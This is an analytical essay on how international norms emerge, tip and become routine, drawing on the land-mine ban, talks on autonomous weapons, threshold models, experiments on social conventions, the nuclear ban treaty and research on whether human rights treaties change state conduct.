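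The United States had supported the idea of a ban, but at Oslo it asked for an exception for Korea and a delay before parts of the treaty applied to it. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. Neither did Russia, China, India or Pakistan. More than 120 states signed that December, fourteen months after Axworthy's invitation.

The treaty was far clearer than the 1996 protocol because it banned the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, with no exceptions for particular places. But the governments that sponsored it left out mines designed to destroy vehicles, even those with devices that set them off when someone tampers with them. Campaigners worried about these mines because they can kill a person who disturbs them as easily as an anti-personnel mine can.

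### Autonomous weapons: staying in

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its operator may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, interviewed by Mark Leon Goldberg, traces international discussion of these weapons to a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council by Christof Heyns, its expert on unlawful killings. States took up the subject the following year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

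The move changed the question under discussion. The CCW deals with armed conflict, so police use of autonomous weapons falls outside it, although a human rights body would obviously be concerned with that use. Delegates also tend to ask which weapons can comply with the existing laws of war. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the 2026 conference, described the task ahead in these terms. But a weapon that cannot comply with the law is arguably illegal already. The ICRC wants to go further, with a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people and on those whose effects are unpredictable, and restrictions on the rest.

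Campaigners accepted the CCW as a forum partly because the leading military powers belong to it, and partly because its members had banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army used them widely. But that ban depended on the American military dropping its objections. The states with the most advanced autonomous weapons programs were not persuaded, and after more than a decade delegates had still not agreed on a treaty.

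They did make some progress. Before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement but left open whether it would be binding. According to Mother Jones (2026), nearly 100 countries then pushed to adopt binding rules quickly, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Russian objections over procedure led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports, and the final session ran past 4 a.m.

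The states agreed to two more years of work, in which experts are to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the final text uses "develop". In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the agreement a "significant achievement" and says that a binding treaty remains possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both assessments are defensible. States have never before agreed to write an instrument on these weapons, but the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding one finished by the end of 2026, and the opponents have given up very little.

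### What campaigners gain and lose by leaving

The CCW has 128 parties, so "nearly 100" is more than three-quarters of them, which would have been enough to adopt binding rules under the voting rule used at Oslo. The land-mine campaign got a treaty fourteen months after Canada's invitation, whereas the talks on autonomous weapons will have lasted about fourteen years when the new mandate ends in 2028.

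The choice of forum explains only part of this difference. Land mines are simple devices that most armies could do without, and by the 1990s the injuries they caused were widely known. Autonomous weapons are harder to define, and several governments expect them to be important in future wars. The land-mine campaign also had the support of Canada, which opened negotiations on a treaty. Austria hosted a large conference on autonomous weapons in 2024 but did not open treaty negotiations.

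Leaving the consensus forum would probably hurt this campaign more than it hurt the campaign against mines. If Mozambique clears its mines and lays no more, fewer Mozambicans lose their legs, whatever Russia does. A ban on autonomous weapons that leaves out the states building the most capable ones would protect fewer people, and governments that fear those states might be reluctant to join. But staying would bring in the military powers only under a text they accept, which may be a weak one. Delay is also a problem, because armies are likely to resist giving up weapons they have come to rely on. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine already use AI to steer themselves over the last 500 meters to a target, according to Mother Jones.

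Campaigners may be able to use more than one forum. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan rejected the Ottawa treaty but eventually accepted some limits on mines by joining the weaker 1996 protocol. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at the final negotiating conference. Within a week, its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote.

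The General Assembly may be a promising place for rules on autonomous weapons too. In October 2026, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to the ICRC. This is more than the nearly 100 that wanted binding rules quickly, perhaps because a state can support "an instrument" without saying whether it should be binding. However, a vote would remove the veto only at the end. If the experts weaken the text over the next two years to keep every government's support, the General Assembly would vote on the weakened version.

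## How many states, and which ones, bring a norm to its tipping point

A norm spreads only if governments accept it, so it can fail to spread even after campaigners win a General Assembly vote on a treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink offer two tentative hypotheses about when a norm reaches its tipping point and begins to spread fast. One is that norms rarely tip before about one-third of all states have adopted them. The other is that some states are critical, so it also matters which states make up that third.

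### Where the one-third figure comes from

Finnemore and Sikkink illustrate the one-third hypothesis with two cases. By 1930, twenty of the world's roughly sixty states had given women the vote. By May 1997, sixty of about 185 states supported a ban on anti-personnel mines. In both cases, many more states soon followed.

The figure for suffrage depends on how one counts. *Women & the Vote* (Teele 2020) finds that more than thirty countries had given women the vote on the same terms as men by 1930. Teele includes countries that enfranchised women around the end of the First World War and then became part of the Soviet Union, which may explain some of the difference between counts. If thirty of sixty states had adopted the norm, it would have tipped at about half.

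The total number of countries is uncertain too. The figure of twenty comes from *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* by Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, which covers 133 countries from 1890 to 1990, and twenty is only 15 percent of 133. Many of these countries were colonies in 1930 and did not control their own voting laws, which is a good reason to leave them out of that year's total. But several of them adopted women's suffrage later, so the group of countries able to adopt the norm was growing while the norm spread. This probably accounts for part of the acceleration.

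Teele estimates that a conqueror or colonial power imposed women's suffrage in 28 percent of the countries that have granted it. These cases raise the count of adopters but are not evidence that governments were persuaded or followed their peers' example.

### Signatures and ratifications

Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states "ratified" the land-mine treaty in December 1997. This is a mistake, because the treaty only opened for signature that month, and only Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified it then. A state that signs the treaty is not bound until it also ratifies it, which often requires parliament's approval. UNODA's *Joining the Mine Ban Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office, says that 122 states signed in Ottawa. Arms Control Association's *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty* gives the same number and adds the Holy See and two Pacific dependencies.

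Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists each state's ratification date under *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*. By these dates, the fortieth ratification, which the treaty needed to enter into force, came in September 1998. Ratifications did not reach one-third of states until late January 1999, more than a year after the supposed cascade.

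The difference matters because the one-third hypothesis fits the growth in support for a mine ban well but the pace of ratification badly. The number of governments supporting a binding ban grew from about fifty to over a hundred before the final negotiations, according to a leaflet for the treaty's twentieth anniversary (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2017). Together with the sixty supporters in May 1997 and the 122 signatures in December, these figures suggest that support grew much faster once it had passed a third of states. Ratification slowed after reaching that level. Sixty-three states joined the treaty in the first fourteen months, which brought the total to just over a third, and only 30 more joined in the next fourteen.

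Neither measure settles the question. Ratifications would probably slow anyway, since the keenest governments with the quickest parliaments go first. The burst of signatures has a simpler explanation than a tipping point, because Canada had set a date for the signing ceremony and no government could sign before it. Signing also commits a government to little. If 122 governments had ratified within days, they would have accepted a legal duty to destroy their stockpiles, which would be much stronger evidence that states had come to regard mines as unacceptable.

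Finnemore and Sikkink suggest in a footnote that where a norm has a treaty, the treaty's entry into force may be a useful proxy for critical mass. For land mines, this would put the tipping point at forty states, a little more than a fifth of the total. But negotiators choose how many ratifications a treaty needs, and they may set the number low so that the treaty takes effect soon.

A more serious problem is that suffrage and land mines were both successes. Every norm that spread widely was at some point adopted by a third of states. To test the hypothesis, a researcher would also need norms that reached a third and stalled, and would have to decide beforehand what counts as adoption. Later statistical work has mostly addressed a different question. Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), found that governments were more likely to ratify human rights treaties when many others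 in their region had done so. This shows that governments pay attention to each other, but it does not identify a threshold. It also suggests that a government may care more about how many of its neighbors have adopted a norm than about the share of states worldwide.

### Critical states

Finnemore and Sikkink give two ways a state can be critical to a norm. First, the norm may be unable to achieve its purpose without that state. France and Britain were critical to the land mine ban in this sense because both produced mines, while states that neither made nor used them were not. Second, a state may have moral standing that sways others. South Africa under Nelson Mandela supported the ban, and this influenced governments around the world, especially in Africa.

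France and Britain, both producers, endorsed the treaty in mid-1997, just after the number of supporting states reached sixty. It is therefore hard to tell whether the number of supporters or the two producers' endorsement did more to start the cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink say only that the producers' decision "could well have contributed". Both countries had also just elected new left-wing governments, so domestic politics may explain their decisions better than the example of sixty other states does.

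Campaigners can largely work out in advance which states are critical to a norm's purpose by asking which ones engage in the conduct it forbids. A state's moral standing is harder to judge before other states have followed it. It is also unclear how many critical states a norm needs. The land-mine norm spread without the United States, Russia or China, and Finnemore and Sikkink accept that critical states need not be unanimous. Without a number, the hypothesis is hard to refute, because whether a norm spreads or stalls, one can say afterwards that the number of critical states supporting it explains the result.

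### Why adoption can tip

Finnemore and Sikkink had no theory of why norms tip, but the sociologist Mark Granovetter had already shown how tipping can happen in a crowd. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), he assumes that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. A person with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone, while someone with a threshold of 80 will join only after 80 others have.

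Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. One rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

Now suppose that the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act, so nobody joins. The riot shrinks from 100 people to one, although only one person's threshold has changed and the average has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A newspaper would probably report that a mob had rioted in the first case and that a lone troublemaker had broken a window in the second.

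If governments behave like this, norms need not all tip at the same share of states, because the tipping point depends on how thresholds are spread out. Granovetter shows this with another crowd of 100, whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the thresholds lie close together, only a few people ever riot. As they become more spread out, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2. A slightly wider spread of thresholds can therefore produce a cascade even if the average person is no more willing to act than before.

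In the model, one participant can also count for more than another. Granovetter considers someone who will join a riot once half the crowd has. If 48 of 100 people are rioting, she stays out. But suppose she knows 20 of the 100, 15 of them are rioting, and she gives people she knows twice the weight of strangers. The rioters then have a weight of 15 × 2 + 33 = 63 out of a total of 20 × 2 + 80 = 120, or 52.5 percent, so she joins. A state with moral standing would count for more in the same way if other governments gave its example extra weight.

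In the square, though, the person whose threshold mattered most had no special standing. She mattered because her threshold filled the gap between the instigator's and everyone else's. A small state could be critical to a norm for the same reason, and Finnemore and Sikkink's two criteria would not identify it.

The model is difficult to use for prediction because nobody can observe thresholds directly. A diplomat may not know how many other states would have to sign before her own government did, and she might not say if she knew. Thresholds can also change when a government loses an election or a war breaks out. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why cascades surprise people than for predicting when the next one will come.

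### Tipping in experiments

Experimenters can control what participants want and see, so they can measure a tipping point far more precisely than historians can. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola et al., 2018) studied ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, the experimenters paired group members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both partners proposed a name for the person without conferring. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Members learned only what their partner had chosen, yet each group soon settled on a single name.

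The researchers then had confederates push for a different name and stick to it whatever their partners did. The share of confederates ranged from about 15 to 35 percent across the groups. They failed to change the convention when they made up less than 25 percent of a group, but at 25 percent or more, most of the other members switched to the new name. In one case, a single additional confederate was enough to change the outcome.

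This result does not directly support the one-third hypothesis, even though a quarter is close to a third. The confederates were committed activists, whereas Finnemore and Sikkink count all the states that have adopted a norm, for whatever reason. Centola and his colleagues also do not claim that the threshold is always 25 percent. In their model, people choose the name that would have worked best with their recent partners, so the threshold rises with the number of past rounds they remember.

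*Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) studied groups that had to change without confederates. Participants repeatedly chose between two options and paid a penalty when their choice differed from others'. Over time their preferences shifted, so that the established choice became worse for the group, but anyone who abandoned it early still paid the penalty. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96 percent of instances whether a group would abandon its harmful norm.

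Many groups kept the norm even though most of their members would have gained from dropping it. This was common even when participants could set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high. Most groups did change when the experimenters helped members reach a common understanding of the benefits of changing. People who moved first tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more. These results fit Sunstein's account of norms that survive because nobody wants to be the first to defy them, and they suggest that a summit or a public declaration could help governments that privately favor a norm discover each other.

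### States that lose by complying

Participants in Centola and colleagues' experiment wanted only to match their partners and did not care which name won. This made it a coordination game, in which each player does best by doing what the others do. In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, most people came to prefer the new option. Governments often face a harder choice, because complying with a norm can mean giving up something valuable no matter what other states do.

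Suppose that disapproval from every other state would do a government 10 units of harm, and that this harm is proportional to the share of states that have adopted the norm. If complying would do it 3 units of harm, the government will join once more than 30 percent of states have. If complying would do it 12 units of harm, it will stay out even when every other state has joined, so no number of small states can tip it. Someone would have to make complying less harmful to the government or staying out more harmful.

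Arms control can be even harder, because the advantage of keeping a weapon may grow as rivals give it up. If that advantage grows faster than the disapproval of keeping the weapon, each new adopter of the norm makes the remaining states less willing to join, which is the reverse of a cascade. Women's suffrage did not have this problem, because letting women vote did not make a country weaker than its neighbors.

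Even practices that look like coordination games may not be. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that families cut their daughters' genitals largely because other families did, since an uncut girl would struggle to marry. If so, a large enough group of families could end the practice by publicly abandoning it together, and the rest would soon follow. We would also expect nearly all families in a community to cut their daughters, or nearly none.

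*Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (Efferson, Vogt, Elhadi and colleagues, 2015) looked for this pattern in 45 communities in Sudan and did not find it. Rates of cutting varied continuously across communities, and families that cut their daughters often lived alongside families that did not. Other people's choices might still influence parents, but apparently not strongly enough to push whole communities to either extreme.

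Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020), in *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions*, then used mathematical models to study when change in one group of families would spread to others. They found that ordinary differences between people can severely limit the spread, even if everyone is inclined to conform. Campaigns often begin with the families most willing to change. This produces quick results, but those families might have changed early anyway, and the remaining ones are the hardest to persuade. A campaign that targets a representative sample of families can more reliably set off wider change, because it wins over some people whom reluctant families would not have expected to change.

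These results are about families, and there are fewer than two hundred governments, so the results may not apply to treaties. But campaigners for a treaty also tend to begin with the states that already agree with them, so a rapid early rise in the number of adopters may be a poor guide to what the remaining states will do.

### The nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows how far a norm can get without the support of the states that matter most to its purpose. It bans developing, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* traces the treaty to the Humanitarian Initiative, a group of states without nuclear weapons that drew attention to the human consequences of nuclear war. All the nuclear-armed states and most NATO members boycotted the negotiations, but 122 states voted for the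 text in July 2017.

When the nuclear ban treaty's first review conference opened on November 30, 2026, the treaty had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). The parties alone are nearly 40 percent of all states, and parties and signatories together are just over half. The treaty had already passed the halfway mark by 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025).

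The treaty has therefore passed one-third on either count, but adoption has slowed. Fifty states ratified it in about three years, and only 25 more joined in the next six. The land-mine treaty gained members much faster from the same point.

| | Land-mine treaty | Nuclear ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | December 1997 | September 2017 |
| Fiftieth ratification | November 1998 | October 2020 |
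| Parties about six years later | 143 | 75 |

This does not strictly contradict the one-third hypothesis, which is only that norms rarely tip before a third of states adopt them. But it shows that campaigners cannot assume a norm will tip once a third of states have adopted it.

The obvious explanation is that critical states have not joined. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists the absentees as the nine nuclear-armed states and the countries under the American "nuclear umbrella" (the NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia). The treaty's members had much less to give up. Ghana and Kyrgyzstan, for example, belong to regional treaties that already forbid them to have nuclear weapons.

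*Чего с них ДЗЯть-то* (2026), the Russian newspaper Kommersant's preview of the conference, notes that none of the 101 states breaks the treaty's prohibitions. The treaty's scientific advisers estimate that the world has about 12,200 nuclear warheads, and they consider growth likely or possible in every nuclear-armed state's arsenal except Israel's. So perfect compliance among the members has not brought the elimination of nuclear weapons any closer.

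The treaty has members with moral standing. South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, presided over the review conference. Kazakhstan, which gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory, proposed an international fund to help victims of nuclear testing. Its government estimates that tests at the Semipalatinsk site exposed more than 1.3 million people to fallout. The example of these two states has evidently not outweighed what the nuclear-armed states believe they gain from their weapons.

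The countries under the American nuclear umbrella may be easier to persuade because they have no arsenals to dismantle, though joining could damage their alliance with the United States. In Granovetter's terms, the thresholds of states that rely on nuclear weapons may be far higher than those of states that had already renounced them. The treaty could then stay near its present size for a long time, even if several allied governments would be willing to follow a NATO member that joined first.

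## How pressure spreads a norm after the tipping point

After the tipping point, many governments adopt a norm even though no movement at home is pushing for it. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute this to socialization, which means using praise, censure, rewards and sanctions to get other states to follow the norm. Some scholars call the process contagion, a word Finnemore and Sikkink find too passive because people work hard to spread the norm.

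### Who applies the pressure, and how

Before anyone can pressure governments to follow a norm, somebody has to watch what they do. The ICRC took on this job after the first Geneva Convention. It collected information about violations and published it to pressure the violators, and it also helped states teach the new rules to their soldiers. Campaign networks and international organizations do similar work for other norms, and they also press governments to pass laws and ratify treaties.

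Once other governments know whether a state complies with a norm, they can praise or criticize that state, and they may add aid or sanctions. Finnemore and Sikkink say the written rules on chemical and biological weapons helped states coordinate nearly universal sanctions on Iraq and intrusive inspections there after the Gulf War.

Few norms have that kind of force behind them, so campaigners mostly rely on criticism. According to *Regime Type and the Efficacy of Naming and Shaming*, which draws on Western press reports and Amnesty International's work, public criticism is associated with better human rights in autocracies but with no change, or a deterioration, in democracies. One reason may be that democracies have opposition parties and a fairly free press, so foreign critics tell people little they did not already know. But critics may also choose targets they expect to give in.

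### Why leaders respond

Finnemore and Sikkink's explanation starts from identity. Once enough states have adopted a norm, following it becomes part of being a proper state, or a proper liberal or European one. Governments then have three possible motives for complying.

The first motive is legitimation. Other states trust a "rogue state" less, which makes it harder for that state to strike deals. Finnemore and Sikkink also stress the effect at home. Citizens judge their government partly by comparing it with foreign ones and by hearing what foreigners say about it, and a government they consider illegitimate has to rely on force. Finnemore and Sikkink think this helps explain why authoritarian governments fell in South Africa, Latin America and southern Europe. If governments adopt norms to gain legitimacy, they should do so most readily when their hold on power is in doubt, and they should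 advertise the decision to their own citizens. The finding that autocracies respond more to criticism fits this motive only if their citizens hear the criticism despite censorship.

Conformity means doing what one's peers do in order to belong. The argument rests on psychology experiments in which people made false statements to avoid disagreeing with a group. We would have evidence of this motive if governments followed their peers even when nobody criticized the holdouts, and paid little attention to states outside their own group.

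Esteem is a more personal motive, since leaders want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves. Campaigners therefore criticize leaders by name and point out where their conduct contradicts their promises. If a leader gave in to such criticism when neither aid nor votes depended on it, that would be evidence of esteem at work. Amy Gurowitz, whom Finnemore and Sikkink cite, argues that Japan was more open than Germany to international norms on refugees because it felt insecure about its standing as a political leader, but the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence. Concern for status can also spread practices that have little to do with morality. Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman, for example, argue that developing states may buy high-tech weapons for prestige rather than for their use in war.

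A government can act from all three motives at once. One way to separate them is to ask whether it would still comply if nobody could find out. Complying in secret would not win it legitimacy or show its peers that it belongs, but a leader who cares about her self-respect might comply anyway. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that it is hard to generalize from individuals' self-esteem to the behavior of states.

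### Telling a cascade from its look-alikes

Many states can adopt the same rule within a few years without any socialization. The table lists the main alternative explanations and the evidence that would support each.

| Process | Why a government adopts the rule | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Socialization | Its peers expect it to | Adoption rises with the share of peers that have adopted, even where no domestic group asks for it |
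| Coercion | A stronger state threatens it | Adopters are mostly states that depend on the strong one, and some drop the rule when the threat ends |
| Independent response | It has the same problem as other states | Adoption follows the problem, whatever other states do |
| Learning | It sees that the rule worked elsewhere | Governments wait for results and copy the successes |
| Payment | It gets aid, trade or membership in return | Adopters are mostly states that received an offer, and they act soon after it |

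Finnemore tested one of these alternatives in a 1993 study of science policy. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, dozens of states set up agencies to direct scientific research. If each state was responding to its own need, it should have created an agency once it had enough scientists or research spending to coordinate. She found instead that countries at very different levels of scientific development created agencies at around the same time, and that UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural organization, had been urging them to do it.

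Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan studied suffrage using event-history analysis, which follows each country until it adopts a rule and estimates how its chance of adopting in a given year depends on its circumstances. They traced the shift from domestic to international influences and compared the effect of many adoptions in one region to "peer pressure". Regional counts of adopters are more informative here than the worldwide count, because the worldwide count rises over time along with trade, schooling and much else, while regional counts differ between countries in the same year.

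Simmons (2012), in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, repeats her finding that governments tend to ratify treaties that many of their neighbors have ratified. But neighbors face similar problems and can easily see how each other's policies work, so the regional pattern could also come from independent responses or learning.

Of the processes that spread a norm, material rewards and sanctions are the hardest to separate from socialization, because Finnemore and Sikkink count them as part of it. The best evidence that social pressure matters on its own comes from states that adopt a norm when nobody has offered them a reward or threatened them with sanctions.

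### The spiral model

Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink described how pressure can change a single repressive government in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), a volume of case studies covering eleven countries. Their "spiral model" extends the boomerang pattern, in which activists seek allies abroad, through five phases:

1. **Repression.** The government's opponents are too weak to challenge it. Nothing changes unless they get information to a network abroad.
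2. **Denial.** Foreigners criticize the government, which replies that its internal affairs are none of their business.
3. **Tactical concessions.** Under continued pressure, the government releases some prisoners or admits investigators. It wants to quiet its critics, but the concessions give its opponents more room to organize.
4. **Prescriptive status.** The government accepts the norm as valid. It ratifies treaties, changes its laws and stops dismissing criticism as interference.
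5. **Rule-consistent behavior.** The government follows the norm as a matter of course.

The Argentine junta made this kind of tactical concession when it admitted human rights investigators to get an export deal. This did not require it to change its beliefs. According to the model, leaders who bargain this way can gradually become committed to human rights because they have to keep defending their record in human rights terms.

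A government can get stuck in any phase or slide back. In 2013, the same three scholars published a second volume, *The Persistent Power of Human Rights*, in which they conceded that they had said too little about how states move from commitment to compliance. Their original model assumed that a government could stop abuses if it wanted to, but some governments do not control their own police or territory. They therefore added capacity building to coercion, incentives and persuasion as ways to bring about compliance. According to the new volume, compliance should be more likely in democracies than in autocracies, in states that control their territory, and when the central government carries out the rules itself. Pressure should work best on governments that are vulnerable to it, either materially or because they care about their standing. The volume also discusses the United States and China,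 over which outsiders have much less leverage.

### Shallow adoption

If many governments ratify a treaty but do nothing more, a graph of ratifications will look like a cascade even though little has changed. Hug and Wegmann (2014) note that 153 states had ratified the UN Convention against Torture, yet the world's average rating on respect for "physical integrity rights", which include freedom from torture, was about the same in 2009 as in 1981. Torture itself had become less common, which the average does not show.

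*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) compared the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records, but the gap was not large. For torture, Hathaway wrote in a summary for general readers, the two groups were on average nearly impossible to tell apart. After she controlled for each country's record in the previous year and for factors such as democracy, income, war and population, no treaty was reliably associated with better conduct, and several were associated with worse.

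The negative results are less reliable than they sound, because some depend on whether Hathaway allowed for fixed differences between countries. Countries that had ratified the Genocide Convention did significantly worse only when she did, and those that had ratified the Convention against Torture only when she did not. Full democracies sometimes did better after ratifying. Those that had joined the Convention on the Political Rights of Women, for example, had fewer men in parliament than expected, but the effect was only about 0.04 percentage points for each year since ratification, after controlling for the previous year's share. However, full democracies that had ratified the Convention against Torture had worse torture ratings than expected.

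Hathaway argues that governments get credit for ratifying a treaty while few people check what they do next. Ratification may then relieve the pressure for real reform.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, reached a similar conclusion from data on 153 states between 1976 and 1999. They rated each state's repression on a five-point scale and counted how many of six core human rights treaties it had ratified. They also counted the international campaign groups and other nongovernmental organizations its citizens belonged to. They then estimated how likely an otherwise average state was to practice "widespread repression", the middle point of the scale.

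| Type of state | Ties to international organizations | No treaties ratified | All six ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | None | 32% | 46% |
| Autocracy | Strong | 24% | 37% |
| Democracy | None | 21% | 33% |
| Democracy | Strong | 14% | 26% |

Ratifying all six treaties was associated with a 12 to 14 percentage point rise in the chance of widespread repression, while strong ties to nongovernmental organizations were associated with a 7 to 9 point fall. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this a "paradox of empty promises". Governments ratify treaties for show, but ratification helps make human rights a standard that activists can hold them to.

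The estimated harm from treaties is much less certain than the table suggests. It lost statistical significance when Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui allowed for changes that affected all states in a given year. They also could not tell whether ratification encouraged repression or whether states already becoming more repressive happened to ratify.

Other research gives reason to suspect that ratification is not to blame. Vreeland, in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, finds that dictatorships that practice torture are more likely to join the Convention against Torture than those that do not. He argues that dictatorships that allow several parties face more defiance and so torture more, but the parties are also strong enough to extract small concessions, such as joining the convention. Allowing several parties would then lead to both the torture and the ratification. Powell and Staton, in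 *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation*, similarly argue that if a government decides jointly whether to ratify and whether to comply, researchers should study the two decisions together.

The ratings may also be misleading. In 2014, the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that human rights monitors had become stricter over the decades, so the same conduct earned a worse rating than before. After he corrected for this, ratings worldwide improved over time, and ratifying the Convention against Torture was associated with better conduct. The evidence that treaties make repression worse is therefore weak, but counting ratifications is still a poor way to measure how much a norm has changed what governments do.

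### Where treaties do change conduct

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2009) replied to the pessimists that human rights treaties work through a country's own citizens, and therefore work better in some countries than in others. People in a stable democracy can make demands on their government but already have most of the rights in the treaties, while people in a stable autocracy have strong reasons to demand those rights but almost no chance of getting them. She expected treaties to matter most in the large group of countries in between, where people have both a motive to organize and some hope of success.

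Her statistical results fit this argument. She tested it on civil and political rights, torture, women's rights and children's rights, using measures such as the fairness of trials, the ratio of girls to boys in elementary schools and the prevalence of child labor. Ratification led to better practices on average, especially in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. She also studied individual cases, including campaigns against torture in Chile and Israel and for women's rights in Japan and Colombia. She considers the combined evidence "pretty compelling" but says no single estimate proves the case.

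Simmons later tested one step of the argument with surveys of well-informed people in the United States and Colombia. She asked whether their government should follow rules against psychological abuse of detainees even if this made it harder to gather intelligence. A random half also read that the Convention against Torture outlaws such abuse and that their country had ratified it. The results suggest that people who know about a treaty commitment hold their government to it. However, answering a survey takes much less effort than joining a protest or going to court.

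Simmons's explanation also complicates the life-cycle model. She deliberately focuses on the effect of making a public, legal promise and leaves aside the broader process of socialization. If she is right, a government may ratify a treaty because of its peers but change its conduct because of its own citizens, perhaps years later. Domestic movements could still decide whether adoption remains shallow, even after the tipping point, when Finnemore and Sikkink think they matter less.

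### Whether norms are changing faster

Finnemore and Sikkink hypothesize that norm change is speeding up, but they base this on only two cases. Women's suffrage took roughly eighty years to emerge, while the norm on violence against women took less than twenty to go from emergence to cascade. They say there is too little information for a firm conclusion.

Much of the difference in speed depends on the starting date. Suffrage took only twenty-six years to reach its tipping point if one counts from the international campaign of 1904 instead of the national one of 1848. Campaigners against violence toward women could also build on existing human rights norms, which the suffragists could not. They may therefore have moved faster because of this grafting rather than because norms in general were spreading faster.

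Other cases give mixed evidence. The land-mine campaign got its treaty within five years of its founding, but Dunant's supporters were faster, getting a convention in 1864, two years after his book. The talks on autonomous weapons are in their second decade.

Comparing only successful norms also makes recent ones seem to tip faster than they do. A norm that campaigners first proposed in 1970 and that takes eighty years to tip will not tip until 2050, so current lists of successful norms leave out the slow successes of recent decades. A fairer test would compare how many of all the norms proposed in each period, including the failures, had tipped after twenty years.

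## How professions and bureaucracies make a norm routine

When a government adopts a norm under pressure from its peers, the soldiers and officials who aim artillery or guard prisoners have to carry it out. For the norm to outlast the pressure, they must follow it without waiting for instructions each time. This is internalization, the last stage of the life cycle.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms become routine through professional training and habit. Professional training teaches people what to value as well as how to do a job. Medical schools train doctors to value life above all else, and armies train soldiers to sacrifice life for certain strategic goals. Governments and international organizations became more professionalized over the twentieth century, so Finnemore and Sikkink expect policy to increasingly reflect the biases of those professions. To explain the role of habit,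 they draw on an older theory of European integration, which held that officials who often worked together on technical problems would come to trust and eventually identify with each other. Finnemore and Sikkink infer that a new procedure can gradually change norms even if nobody meant it to.

Organizations can also write a norm into their ordinary procedures. Suppose an air force's planning form has a box for expected civilian deaths. An officer who cares little about civilians still has to estimate how many will die, and his superior can see the number. Legal review makes it somebody's job to object to plans that violate the norm, and promotion criteria give ambitious people a reason to act as if they believed in it. An organization can therefore follow a norm fairly reliably before most of its members are convinced.

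How well the norm holds up depends on why people follow it. In *The Roots of Restraint in War*, a study the ICRC launched in 2018, Terry and McQuinn separate three motives. A soldier may spare a prisoner because he fears punishment, because his unit expects it, or because he thinks it is right. They regard personal conviction as full internalization of the norm and fear of punishment as none. Soldiers with any of these motives behave alike while someone is watching. But a soldier who fears punishment may kill a prisoner when he is alone, and one who goes along with his unit may do so after a transfer to a less restrained unit.

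### Ecologists and economists

Finnemore and Sikkink cite the political scientist Peter Haas, who studied the clean-up of the Mediterranean. Ecologists persuaded governments around the sea to create new agencies for the work and staff them with like-minded ecologists. After that, a minister who asked his own officials about sewage got an ecologist's answer, whereas campaigners outside government would have had to persuade each new minister again.

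Governments that agreed to set up such agencies may already have cared more about pollution than others did, in which case the ecologists deserve less of the credit. Haas's account of Algeria somewhat weakens this objection. The Algerian government at first dismissed pollution control as a concern of rich countries, then came to support the clean-up as ecologists gained influence in the country.

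The World Bank economists who resisted norms about basic needs were also following their professional training. They had to justify each project as "good economics", which meant comparing its costs with its benefits. An engineer can estimate how much freight a new road will carry and what that is worth. Putting a money value on a poor family having enough to eat is much harder, so projects meant to meet basic needs tended to look weak in the comparison. An economist could reject them by applying the standard she had learned, without any hostility to the poor.

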